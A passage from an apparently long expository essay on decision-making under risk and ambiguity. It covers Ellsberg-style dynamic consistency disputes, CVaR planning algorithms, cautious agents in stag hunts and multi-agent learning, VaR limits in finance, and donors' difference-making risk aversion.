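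### The dispute over Ellsberg's choices

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that such cases show Ellsberg's choices to be mistaken (*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, 2008, published in a journal in 2009 as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*). Their examples use an urn like Ellsberg's, so we describe them using his 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. The prize is worth 10.

Suppose the agent wins if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the agent learns this and chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black. Before the news, planning to choose black amounts to a bet on "black or yellow", worth 6.67, and planning to choose red amounts to a bet on "red or yellow", worth 3.33. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of black could be anywhere from zero to two thirds. A bet on black is then worth nothing and a bet on red is worth 3.33, so the agent switches to red.

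If the agent had paid 1 for the chance to choose black, it would end up with 9 on red or yellow and −1 on black. A free bet on "red or yellow" would have given it 10 on red or yellow and 0 on black. Both sides of the dispute regard this outcome as irrational.

The agent can avoid this inconsistency by keeping to its plan or by foreseeing that it will switch, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein find the consequences of both as embarrassing as the inconsistency itself. They suggest that people who make Ellsberg's choices are misapplying a habit of avoiding unknown odds, which is sensible when an opponent may have fixed the odds but not in an experiment where no one can.

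Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that a theory can have any two of three features: room for every attitude to ambiguity, dynamic consistency and consequentialism. He thinks no principle of rationality determines which one to give up. The economist Klaus Nehring offers a different defence, arguing that a rational agent facing ambiguity aims for a robust choice. Because what is robust depends on the context, he argues, the agent may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

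### Keeping to the plan

In the coin example, keeping to the plan means taking the second toss after tails. An agent using CVaR will do this only if it raises α to 100% after tails, because the half of outcomes it originally ignored all followed heads. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) describes the general pattern, in which the best plan adjusts the risk level as outcomes arrive.

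The drawback is that the agent's choice after tails depends on what heads would have paid, even though heads can no longer happen. The agent gambles only if heads would have paid more than 60. If heads had paid 50 instead of 100, the plan to gamble would have scored 35 and the plan to take the sure payment 40.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein give a similar example with a sunk cost. Suppose the agent can pay 3 in advance to receive the prize of 10 if the ball is yellow, and otherwise gets nothing in that case. As before, it chooses between red and black if the ball isn't yellow. The best plan is to pay and then choose black, which is worth 3.67. If the fee were 4, the best plan would be to keep the money and choose red, which is worth 3.33. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, the agent therefore chooses black if it paid and red if it didn't, even though the payment doesn't affect the prize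 for either colour.

The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed adjusting the agent's set of distributions so that the planned choice stays optimal. Here, an agent that has paid rules out every urn with fewer than 15 black balls, while one that hasn't paid rules out none of them. Siniscalchi replies that the whole purpose of this approach is to let beliefs depend on the context. But he has misgivings of his own, because an agent may perceive different amounts of ambiguity in two problems after receiving the same information in both.

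The original plan made sense because fewer balls of one colour mean more of the other, so black and yellow hedge each other. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the hedge is gone, and the only remaining reason to choose black is that the agent planned to.

### Foreseeing later choices

An agent can instead predict its later choices and select the best plan it will actually carry out. In the coin example, it expects to take the sure 40, so its prospects score 40. It would pay up to 20 before the first toss to bind itself to the gamble.

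In the urn example, the agent would rather bet on "black or yellow" without more information than learn whether the ball is yellow and end up choosing red. It would pay up to 3.33, a third of the prize, to avoid free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare the agent to a statistician who chooses to look at only some of the data.

Siniscalchi answers that the agent is paying for commitment and doesn't dislike information as such. If it could bind itself to any plan, information could never hurt, because it could always plan to ignore it. He gives a variant in which the news would help an agent that could commit. Without the news, the agent can bet only on "red or yellow", which is worth 3.33, or on black, which is worth nothing. With the news and the power to commit, it could win on both black and yellow, which is worth 6.67. With the news but no power to commit, it would choose red again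 and be no better or worse off than without the news.

The two sides also disagree about whether the wish to commit is reasonable. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away their cigarettes, because the urge to smoke has a physical cause. But they argue that an agent's way of handling ambiguity is a model the agent made and can change. Siniscalchi replies that theorists should consider only preferences that have survived the agent's reflection, and that a wish to commit is then as legitimate as the smoker's. This reply defends an agent that has already settled on its preferences, but an agent still deciding which rule to adopt can count the need to avoid free information as a reason against maxmin expected utility.

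### Nested risk measures and restricted sets

A nested risk measure makes the agent consistent by changing how it scores plans. The agent starts at the last stage, calculates the CVaR there, and treats the result as a payoff at the previous stage. In the coin example, the second toss scores 20, so the plan to gamble also scores 20. The plan to take the sure payment scores 40, so the agent chooses it from the start. According to *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (2015), Andrzej Ruszczyński proved in 2010 that time-consistent risk measures can take this nested form.

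Nesting can make an agent extremely cautious, as *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) points out. Suppose ten fair tosses each pay 1 on heads and nothing on tails. The average total in the worst half of cases is 3.8. If the agent applies CVaR at 50% after each toss and works backwards, the score is 0, a total that occurs in only one case out of 1,024. The score depends on how often the agent learns results. If it learned all ten at once, the nested score would be 3.8.

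The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider developed a similar remedy for maxmin expected utility. It restricts the sets of distributions an agent may use. If a set allows some probability for a piece of news, and some probability for what follows the news, it must also allow the two together. Ellsberg's urn may contain no yellow balls, in which case the ball drawn is certain not to be yellow. It may instead contain no black balls, in which case a ball that isn't yellow is certain to be red. The agent must combine these two certainties and allow for the ball being certainly red, although it knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are red. "Black or yellow" is then worth nothing and "red or yellow" is worth 3.33, so the agent is consistent but no longer makes Ellsberg's choice.

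In 2009 the mathematicians Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer studied rules that depend only on the probabilities of the final payoffs. They showed that, under certain technical conditions, the only such rules that stay consistent over time are those that rank options by expected utility. If adding a fixed sum to every payoff must also add that sum to the score, the utility function has to be linear or exponential.

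### Computing the best CVaR policy

Researchers usually model multi-stage decisions as Markov decision processes. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state with known probabilities. To maximise the expected total reward, it needs to know only its current state and how much time is left. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, note that the same information is enough with exponential utility. But the best policy for CVaR generally depends on what has already happened.

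Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott solved this problem in 2011 by adding the total reward so far to the state. Their method uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which the agent chooses a level t and deducts the average shortfall below it. For any fixed t, minimising the average shortfall is an expected-utility problem, so an agent that keeps t fixed is consistent. In the coin example, the best t is 100. After tails, the second toss falls short of 100 by 40 on average, while the sure payment falls short by 60, so the agent still gambles. It would change its choice only if it recalculated t.

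This method finds the best policy but can be hard to use in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) explains that the method makes the reward signal sparse. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that many researchers settle for policies without memory, and that programs trained only on their worst runs learn slowly because their training ignores successful runs. But *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) shows that a program doesn't need to track a running total if it only has to decide when to stop and collect a single payoff.

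In 2015 Yinlam Chow and three colleagues proposed tracking the risk level instead. It always lies between 0 and 1, so a computer can cover the range with a grid of values. Many later papers adopted the method, and some applied it to automated vehicles. But in 2023 Hau, Delage and colleagues proved that the method can miss the best policy no matter how fine the grid is (*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*).

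In the counterexample, α is 50% and the agent is equally likely to start in either of two states. In one, it receives 10. In the other, it chooses between 0 for sure and a gamble that pays 100 with 60% probability and −50 otherwise. Planning to gamble gives a CVaR of −14 and planning to take the 0 gives a CVaR of 0, so the best possible CVaR is 0, but the method returns 4.

The error comes from doing two steps in the wrong order. CVaR is the lowest expected payoff over a set of altered probabilities, so the agent should choose a policy first and then find the worst alteration for it. The method instead finds the best action for each alteration. It selects the gamble if the altered probability of the state with the choice is above 60%, and the sure 0 if that probability is below 60%. No real agent can choose this way, because the altered probabilities exist only in the calculation. Hau and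 colleagues show that a similar method does work for VaR.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) examine why the method fails. They also prove that in some problems no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting value of α, and recommend training a separate policy for each value of interest.

### One bet against many

An agent who faces the same bet repeatedly also has to choose between judging each stage and judging the whole plan. Suppose the bet pays 3 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent maximises CVaR with α at 10%.

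| Number of independent bets | Average total | CVaR of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | −2.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 65 |

The agent would refuse one bet and would find four together even worse, but it would accept a package of 100. The average total grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the typical spread around it grows only with the square root of that number. The chance of losing money overall on 100 bets is below one in ten million.

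The economist Paul Samuelson objected to this kind of reasoning in 1963. He had offered some colleagues a coin toss in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused, but said he would accept 100 such tosses. Over 100 tosses he would win $5,000 on average, with about a one in 2,300 chance of losing money overall.

Samuelson argued that the colleague was being inconsistent. If the colleague would refuse a single toss at any level of wealth he might reach, then after 99 tosses he would want to refuse the last one, so 99 tosses must be better than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and none at all is best. Samuelson added that more tosses make an overall loss less likely but raise the largest possible loss, from $100 for one toss to $10,000 for 100.

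This argument assumes that the colleague maximises expected utility and would refuse one toss at every relevant level of wealth. A defender of expected utility can reply, as with Rabin's small gamble, that it is a mistake to refuse at all of those levels.

An agent that maximises CVaR can refuse one bet and accept a series of 100 without contradiction, but it may not be able to carry out its plan. When one bet remains, the total so far is fixed and adds the same amount to the score of either choice. The last bet therefore scores −1, and the agent refuses it. If it foresees this, it will treat the 99th bet as the last and refuse that too, and so on back to the first. To get the benefit of the series, it needs a way to commit itself to finishing it.

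An agent that applies CVaR to each bet separately refuses all 100 and gains nothing, although the series as a whole has a CVaR of 65. It does better if it chooses a policy for the whole series and keeps t fixed. It then bets while its total is below t and stops once it reaches t, so it may accept a bet early and refuse an identical one later.

But this works only if the agent can afford the early losses. If it has 3 to stake and can't borrow, it has about a 16% chance of running out of money. The worst 10% of cases would then all be losses of 3, so refusing the whole series would be better.

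Repetition doesn't help either if the bets share unknown odds. Suppose the chance of winning is the same for every bet but could be anywhere between 20% and 60%. The lowest expected payoff is −0.2 for one bet and −20 for 100, so an agent that uses maxmin expected utility and refuses one bet should also refuse a package of 100.

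## What happens when every agent protects its own floor

A rule that suits one agent can have bad results when everyone follows it. In some of the games described earlier, two maximin players do better than they would in equilibrium. In the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, they do worse.

### The stag hunt

Two hunters each choose between stag and hare without knowing what the other will do. If both hunt stag, they catch it and each get 4. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. A hunter can catch a hare without help, and it is worth 3. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria.

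Suppose a hunter thinks its partner will hunt stag with probability q. Stag is then worth 4q on average, so an agent that maximises expected utility hunts stag if q is at least 75%. An agent that maximises CVaR considers only the worst fraction α of cases. If 1 − q is less than α, these are all the cases in which the partner stays away and some in which it joins, so the CVaR of stag is

4 × (α − (1 − q)) / α.

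This reaches 3 when q = 1 − α/4. At α = 20%, the agent needs to be 95% sure of its partner.

A maximin agent always hunts hare, because hunting stag could yield 0. Two such agents get 3 each when they could have had 4. This is a collective defeat, because each agent follows its rule and together they produce a result that is worse, by a standard they share, than one they could have reached. A single maximin agent that controlled both hunters would send them both after the stag.

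Agents that maximise expected utility can also end up hunting hare if each expects the other to, and two CVaR agents will both hunt stag if each is sure enough that the other will. But caution makes the better equilibrium harder to reach and easier to lose. Suppose 90% of a large group hunt stag, and everyone meets a random partner each day. Stag hunters average 3.6 and hare hunters get 3, so agents that maximise expected utility switch to stag until everyone hunts it. For agents that use CVaR at 20%, stag scores 2 and hare still scores 3, so they switch to hare until everyone hunts that instead.

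Larger hunts require even more confidence in each participant. If a hunt needs ten people who decide independently, an expected-utility agent joins only if each of the other nine is at least 96.9% likely to come. A CVaR agent with α at 20% joins only if each is at least 99.4% likely to come.

Agents can avoid the problem if they can make binding agreements. Suppose each hunter promises to hunt stag and to pay the other hunter 3 if it breaks the promise. An agent that hunts stag then gets at least 3, while one that hunts hare could end up with nothing, so a maximin agent hunts stag.

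### Caution about payoffs and caution about learning

Programs that learn by trial and error have a further difficulty, because their partners keep changing. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) studies how this can destroy cooperation. A learning agent occasionally tries hare to see what happens, and its partner can't distinguish these experiments from a real change of behaviour. If the experiments are too frequent, the partner switches to hare, which gives the first agent a reason to switch too. In our example, expected-utility agents can tolerate experiments up to 25% of the time, but CVaR agents with α at 20% can tolerate them only up to 5%.

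Ganguly and colleagues use another measure of caution, which scores stag by its mean payoff minus β times its standard deviation. Let stag pay c if the partner joins and s otherwise, let hare pay h, and let Δ = c − s. Without caution, the agent needs its partner to join with probability p* = (h − s)/Δ. With caution, it is indifferent between stag and hare when

s + qΔ − βΔ√(q(1 − q)) = h.

Subtracting s and dividing by Δ gives

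q − β√(q(1 − q)) = p*.

When β is small, the new threshold is therefore about p* + β√(p*(1 − p*)). Ganguly and colleagues divide the second term by Δ, but this doesn't follow from their own condition. It would also make the threshold depend on the unit of payment, since counting in pence instead of pounds would make Δ a hundred times larger. They are right, though, that the threshold rises for every positive β. In our example, setting β to 0.5 raises it from 75% to 90%. At 90%, stag has a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so its score is 3.

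Their remedy makes the agent adjust its behaviour less when its partner is harder to predict, without changing the payoffs. After hunting stag, the agent multiplies its usual adjustment by 1/(1 + βv), where v = p(1 − p) and p is its running estimate of the chance that its partner joins. With β = 1, the adjustment shrinks by 20% when p is 50% and by 8% when p is 90%.

This lowers the threshold only if the agent's recent average payoff is above the value of a hare. That follows from the condition Ganguly and colleagues start from, although they claim that the threshold always falls. In our example with β = 1, an agent that has been averaging 3.8 needs its partner to join about 71% of the time instead of 75%, while an agent that has been averaging 2.5 needs about 77%. The method can therefore help agents keep cooperating, which is its stated purpose, but it may not help them start.

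In their main experiment, the damped agent settled on hunting stag, an agent that amplified its adjustments settled on hare, and a standard learner hunted stag about 63% of the time. The opponent chose its strategy at random at every step and didn't learn, so the experiment didn't test whether two learners would disrupt each other's learning. In another simulation, where the partner's behaviour was 40% noise, cautious agents ended up cooperating about half the time and the others more than 90% of the time. The two experiments are hard to compare because Ganguly and colleagues call β = 1 risk-seeking in the first and risk-averse in the second.

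### When caution stops free-riding

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, find that caution can make agents contribute more. In one of their games, two partners each receive 1 if at least one of them does a job, and each partner who does it loses 0.4. An agent that works therefore gets 0.6 for certain, while one that shirks gets 1 if its partner works and 0 otherwise. Shirking is the riskier choice because its payoff depends on the partner.

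| Rule | Chance of the partner joining that makes stag worthwhile | Chance of the partner working that makes shirking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 75% | 60% |
| CVaR, α = 50% | 87.5% | 80% |
| CVaR, α = 20% | 95% | 92% |
| Maximin | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

In both games, a more cautious agent relies less on its partner. That makes it give up the stag but do the job.

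If one partner works and the other shirks, they average 0.8. If both are cautious, both work and each gets only 0.6, because the second worker's effort adds nothing. Caution does better when partners change. Suppose many pairs have each settled into one worker and one shirker, and we then match these agents at random. A quarter of the new pairs contain two shirkers, who get nothing, and the overall average falls to 0.55. Cautious agents still get 0.6 with any cautious partner.

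Qu and colleagues measure caution by entropic risk, which scores an uncertain payoff u as

−(1/τ) × log E[exp(−τu)].

The score is close to the average payoff when τ is small and approaches the worst payoff as τ grows. It also equals the lowest value an imagined adversary could achieve, by changing the partner's strategy, for the agent's expected payoff plus a penalty for departing from the partner's real strategy. With τ = 1, an agent that must play either stag or hare with certainty hunts stag only if its partner joins with probability at least 97%. In the job game, it shirks only if its partner works with probability at least 71%.

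Qu and colleagues combine this with bounded rationality, where agents sometimes choose worse options but choose better ones more often. If no agent can improve its score by changing strategy alone, the result is a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. For two-player games like the job game, they prove that the largest possible difference between the players' efforts shrinks as the players become more risk-averse. A free-rider has the most to lose if its partner stops working, so a cautious agent does some of the work itself.

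Caution can leave both partners better off. Suppose two robots push an object towards a target. Each robot's loss is half the square of the remaining distance plus half the square of its own effort. In the ordinary equilibrium, each supplies a third of the push needed, so the object stops short. Both would do better if each supplied 40%. Moderately cautious robots push harder in case their partner pushes less, which brings them closer to 40%, but overly cautious robots push too hard.

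Qu and colleagues tested the idea in a simple version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which agents share the reward for putting onins in a pot but each loses reward for its own movements. With a standard training method, one agent always learned to stay still while the other worked. Two agents that had learned to stay still did badly when paired. Cautious agents both worked, scored higher and did just as well with new partners. In a chasing game, cautious agents scored slightly lower than standard ones with familiar partners but higher with new ones.

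In another test, pairs of small language models debated school maths problems. Cautious training made both models more likely to finish with the right answer in all six pairings. The largest gain was from 71% to 85%, but the other five were below five percentage points.

### Whether learning settles down

Risk aversion can also help agents that would otherwise keep reacting to each other. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2026) uses the example of a firm and an inspector. The firm gets 3 if it obeys the rules. If it breaks them, it gets 5 without an inspection and 0 with one. The inspector prefers to inspect only a firm that breaks the rules. In equilibrium, the inspector inspects 40% of the time and the firm breaks the rules 60% of the time.

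Learners that adjust their strategies gradually may never settle there. When the firm breaks the rules more often, the inspector visits more, so the firm starts to obey and the inspector stops visiting. Zhang and Mazumdar found that agents with bounded rationality settled sooner the more risk-averse they were, but on a different result, with fewer inspections and more obedience.

Zhang and Mazumdar prove that their algorithm converges if the agents' risk aversion and bounded rationality meet certain conditions, which don't depend on the game's payoffs. In a gridworld, a game played on a grid of squares, cooperating always earns a medium reward, while defecting earns a high reward or nothing. The cautious choice is to cooperate, as in the job game. Ten training runs with cautious agents gave consistent results, while ten with risk-neutral agents varied widely. In a chasing game, cautious agents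 averaged 36.7 over five runs, compared with 35.5 for the better of two standard methods, but this lead is smaller than the variation between runs.

Caution alone doesn't make equilibria easy to find. In *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures*, Gangwani and Sinha (2026) study games in which players apply CVaR and similar measures to uncertain payoffs, without bounded rationality. An equilibrium exists, but finding even an approximate one is in general as hard as finding an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players are cautious about uncertain payoffs, not about what other players will do. For example, if a stag were equally likely to be worth 8 or 0, CVaR agents with α at 20% would hunt hare even if each were certain that the other would hunt stag.

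Convergence also has limited value if agents converge on a bad result. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, tested risk-averse agents in a stag hunt on a nine-by-nine grid. The most cautious pairs settled on hunting hare, with a combined return of about 20. Less cautious pairs settled on hunting stag and earned about 60. When partners began to behave erratically, the hare hunters kept a larger share of their return, but the stag hunters could lose two thirds of theirs before falling to the 20 that the hare hunters started with.

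The same method gave better results in Overcooked. When a partner repeated one fixed action 30% of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60% to 80% of their return, while risk-neutral ones kept less than 40%. This time the percentages reflect a real advantage, because agents with different levels of caution had done about equally well with their usual partners.

### Optimism

If caution keeps agents away from the stag, they might do better by being optimistic. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the signs in the entropic formula, so that good outcomes count for more. With β as the degree of optimism, the score becomes

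(1/β) × log E[exp(βu)].

With β = 1, an agent hunts stag if its partner is at least 36% likely to join.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where two agents get the best reward by meeting at one position but lose 10 if either moves to a neighbouring one. Risk-neutral agents mostly settled at a safer position with a lower reward, while optimistic agents found the best one. In a second task, two agents had to balance a ball on a table. Optimistic agents averaged 169.2 over ten runs, slightly more than the 167.1 averaged by ordinary learners, and their results varied less.

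The agents in both tasks received the same reward and learned by the same method, so each one's optimism was likely to be correct. Optimism can lower an agent's reward when its partner is less willing to cooperate. An agent that hunts stag with a partner that joins 40% of the time averages 1.6, when it could have had 3 by hunting hare.

Risk-neutral agents don't always choose stag either. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), pairs of AI learners settled on hare in every version of a one-off stag hunt, while most pairings that included a simulated human settled on stag.

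### VaR limits in financial markets

Limits on each trader's risk can also leave traders as a group worse off. Suppose many traders each have capital of 10, and regulators require this to cover their losses on 99% of days. If the traders estimate that the price will fall by more than 10% on only 1% of days, each can hold assets worth 100. A 2% fall in the price reduces each trader's assets to 98 and capital to 8. Each can now hold only 80, so each has to sell 18. If these sales push the price down by another 1%, each trader loses a further 0.8 and has to sell about 7 more. The fall may also make traders raise their estimates of risk, which would further reduce the amount they can hold.

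In 2004 the economists Jon Danielsson, Hyun Song Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand modelled a market in which traders had VaR limits and estimated risk from past prices. After a bad shock, prices fell further and stayed low for longer than without the limits. Each trader calculates risk as if prices were set by nature, although other traders with the same limit help to set them.

VaR limits can also increase an investor's own worst losses, as Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro showed in 2001. Suppose an investor with wealth of 100 and logarithmic utility can buy contracts that each pay 1 if a particular state occurs. The last column shows the investor's choice if a VaR limit requires a 95% chance of ending with at least 90.

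| State | Probability | Price of a contract | Wealth without a limit | Wealth with a VaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70% | 0.50 | 140 | 121 |
| Poor | 26% | 0.40 | 65 | 90 |
| Disaster | 4% | 0.10 | 40 | 35 |

The investor meets the limit by buying more protection against the poor state, and pays for it partly by buying less protection against the disaster. Basak and Shapiro also found that investors with VaR limits make a falling market more volatile and a rising market less volatile. They suggested limiting the expected loss instead of its probability. The Basel Committee's later change from VaR to CVaR addresses the same weakness, but it doesn't prevent simultaneous selling, because a CVaR limit also tightens as traders lose capital.

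Defenders of these limits point out that banks might take much larger risks without them, since lenders and taxpayers bear some of the losses. Suppose a bank with capital of 10 would hold assets worth 250 if there were no limit. A 4% fall in prices would use up all its capital, and it might have to sell everything. If the limit had kept its assets to 100, the bank would still have capital of 6 after the same fall and would need to sell only 36 to get back within the limit, so the limit can prevent much more selling in a crisis than it causes.

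Simultaneous selling is also less of a danger if banks hold different assets. In 2002 the economist Philippe Jorion found that the trading results of large American banks were only weakly correlated, which suggests they held different assets. His evidence predates the crisis of 2007–09, when many banks lost money on similar mortgage investments.

Regulators can also design limits that tighten less in a crisis. If banks always base their risk estimates on a past period of severe stress, as the Basel Committee now requires for expected shortfall, a new shock raises those estimates by less. The committee's rules also let national regulators demand extra capital in good times, normally up to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. They can then reduce the requirement in bad times so that banks can absorb losses without selling assets. This works only if regulators impose the requirement before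 the crisis begins.

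## Agents who share an aim

Each hunter in the stag hunt cares about its own meal, but donors, researchers and jurors often share an aim, such as fewer deaths or a correct verdict. They can judge an option by the total result or by their own contribution to it. An agent that maximises the expected number of lives saved chooses the same option either way, because its contribution is the total minus the number that would have been saved without it, and it can't change that number. A cautious agent's choice may depend on which of the two it considers.

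### Two kinds of caution

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) defines the difference an agent makes as how much better the outcome is than if the agent had done nothing. An agent with difference-making risk aversion will accept a smaller difference on average in return for a more certain one.

They describe a donor with $1,000 to give to a charity that distributes mosquito nets or one that treats children for parasitic worms. The donor thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Suppose these chances are independent. Suppose also that the whole gift would save 2.2 lives if spent on nets that work, or do as much good as saving 2 lives if spent on deworming that works. Giving everything to the nets then saves 1.1 lives on average, while splitting the gift equally does as much good as saving 1.05. But splitting lowers the chance of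 achieving nothing from 50% to 25%. A donor whose utility is the square root of the difference the gift makes will split it, because splitting has an expected utility of 0.87, compared with 0.74 for giving everything to the nets.

Suppose a donor's utility is the square root of the total number of lives saved by all donors. If the other donors will save 10,000 lives whatever happens, a second extra life adds almost as much utility as the first, so the donor gives everything to the nets. If the other donors have given everything to the nets, the donor gives everything to deworming, which may still do some good if the nets fail.

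Greaves and colleagues suggest that the first kind of caution also explains why many donors prefer funding health charities to funding work that reduces the risk of human extinction, even if they accept that the extinction work does more good on average. A $1,000 gift to that work might have one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing extinction, so it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

Wanting to make a large difference can be strange even without uncertainty. Suppose a severe landslide would threaten 20 people, of whom a rescuer could save six, and a mild one would threaten three, of whom the rescuer could save two. A rescuer who always preferred to make a bigger difference would hope for the severe landslide. That hope is harmless, because the rescuer can't choose the landslide and will help in either case. Caution about the difference one makes is more serious, because it changes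 what agents do.

### Rejecting a better gamble

Greaves and colleagues show this with an example called "Swap and sweeten", in which a fair coin decides how good the world will be.

| Option | Total on heads | Total on tails | Difference on heads | Difference on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Swapped | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Sweetened | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |

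Original and Swapped both give an even chance of a total of 10 or 20. Sweetened is better than Swapped by x on tails, so it stochastically dominates Original. But the difference Original makes is certain, while the difference Sweetened makes could be zero.

With square-root utility, Original scores √10, or about 3.16, and Sweetened scores half of √(20 + x). The scores are equal when x is 20, so the agent rejects Sweetened when x is below 20. A footnote in the paper gives the limit as 2.5, which doesn't fit the paper's table. Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² also gives a limit of 20. A maximin agent that considers only the difference it makes itself rejects Sweetened however large x is.

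An agent that applied the same square root to the total would choose Sweetened for any positive x. Greaves and colleagues conclude that difference-making risk aversion can't be pure benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever is better for the world. Original does leave the world better off if the coin lands heads, but the coin is fair and nothing else depends on it, so it is hard to see why someone who cared only about the world would prefer a good result on heads to a better one on tails.

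### Two cautious donors

In "Anticorrelated altruistic risks", two donors, Rio and Renzo, each choose between a safe project and a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing x lives. A risky project saves either four lives or none, with equal probability. The two risky projects depend on the same chance event in opposite ways, so if both donors choose risky, exactly one project succeeds and four lives are saved for certain. Two safe projects are worth 4 − 2x lives. The table gives the totals when x is 0.2.

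| | Rio chooses safe | Rio chooses risky |
|---|---|---|
| Renzo chooses safe | 3.6 | 1.8 or 5.8 |
| Renzo chooses risky | 1.8 or 5.8 | 4 |

If each donor's utility is the square root of its own difference, safe scores √1.8, or 1.34, and risky scores 1. These scores don't depend on the other donor's choice, so both choose safe. Together they end up with 3.6, although both know that 4 was available and would have been better.

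Agents that care only about the total can also get a poor result. Each may misjudge what the other will do, or they may settle on the worse of two equilibria, as in the stag hunt. Rio and Renzo could settle on the two safe projects in this way if they applied the square root to the total. When Renzo chooses safe, Rio scores 1.90 by choosing safe and 1.87 by choosing risky, so neither donor would switch alone.

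A phone call would solve this problem. Once the donors had agreed on the risky projects, each would score 2 by keeping to the agreement and 1.87 by breaking it. But it wouldn't help donors who were cautious about the difference they themselves make, because each would still prefer the safe project after learning that the other had chosen the risky one.

Greaves and colleagues therefore define a strong form of collective defeat, in which the agents agree on the probabilities but, for every Nash equilibrium, some other combination of choices is at least as good in every state and better in some. This can't happen if all the agents maximise the expected value of the same utility function. The combination with the highest expected utility is then an equilibrium, because no agent can raise that expected utility by changing only their own choice. No other combination can be at least as good in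 every state and better in some, because it would then have a higher expected utility.

The argument also depends on the premise that purely benevolent agents can't suffer strong collective defeat. Greaves and colleagues test this premise with two agents, Hong and Liu, who care only about the total number of lives saved but differ in how cautious they are. This version uses round numbers and lists the result on heads first.

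| | Liu chooses plan 1 | Liu chooses plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hong chooses plan 1 | 50 or 150 | 1 or 201 |
| Hong chooses plan 2 | 98 for certain | 49 or 149 |

Hong, whose utility is the square root of the total, prefers plan 2 whatever Liu does because it reduces the spread. Liu, who maximises the average, also prefers plan 2 whatever Hong does because it adds one life on average. Together they save 49 or 149 lives, depending on the coin. If both had chosen plan 1, they would have saved one more life however the coin landed.

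Greaves and colleagues offer two replies. The first is that benevolence may require a particular attitude to risk, in which case Hong or Liu isn't fully benevolent. The second is that the definition could exclude cases that arise because agents differ in their caution. The second reply is easier to accept, since Hong and Liu's problem would disappear if they shared either attitude. But Rio and Renzo already have identical attitudes and still do worse than they could.

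Caution about ambiguity can have the same effect. Suppose two donors can each bet on the known urn, which has 50 black balls, or the unknown urn, which has between 40 and 60. One donor wins if the ball drawn from the chosen urn is black, and the other wins if it is red. A win saves 10 lives with the known urn and 10.5 with the unknown one. A donor that applies maxmin expected utility to the lives its own bet saves values the bets at 5 and 4.2, so it chooses the known urn. If both donors do this, they are certain to save 10 lives, but they would have been certain to save 10.5 if both had chosen the unknown urn.

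### Defences of caution about one's own difference

Some people may want to make a difference because it gives their lives meaning. Someone who has saved hundreds of children has done something significant, while someone who gave everything to prevent a disaster that was never going to happen may feel the sacrifice was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues accept that this wish explains many donors' choices, but reply that a donor who finds meaning in benevolence can't coherently get it from preferences that conflict with benevolence. This doesn't answer a donor who openly values personal achievement, but that donor can't claim to be acting only for other people's benefit.

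Another defence applies the caution to the group instead of the individual. If Rio and Renzo were cautious about the difference they make together, they would both choose the risky option. But they would have to explain why the group includes only the two of them. Extending the group to everyone would lead back towards caution about the total.

*Better difference-making views* is sympathetic to this kind of caution but objects to measuring every option against doing nothing. Almost any action might backfire, for example by changing the weather and causing a tornado somewhere. Inaction might also cause a tornado, but in a different state of the world. If the two risks are equal, a cautious agent gives more weight to the tornado it might cause than to the one it might prevent, so it prefers to do nothing.

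One proposed remedy is an S-shaped utility function, which gives less than proportional weight to large losses as well as large gains. The agent then has no general bias towards inaction, but it can still choose Original over Sweetened because it gives less than proportional weight to large gains.

A second remedy is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them with the sorted outcomes of doing nothing. The differences are then 10 and 10 for Original, and 10 and 10 + x for Sweetened, so the agent chooses Sweetened. Sorting doesn't help Rio and Renzo, though. If Renzo chooses risky and Rio does nothing, the total is 0 or 4. If Rio also chooses risky, the total is 4 either way, so the sorted differences are 4 and 0. The safe project still gives 1.8 in both cases, and Rio still prefers it.

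A third remedy is to use each option in turn as the standard of comparison, but this can favour long shots. Saving one person for certain has a tiny chance of being 999,999 lives worse than taking a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million people, and a cautious agent may give that possibility great weight.

### Spreading a risk over many people

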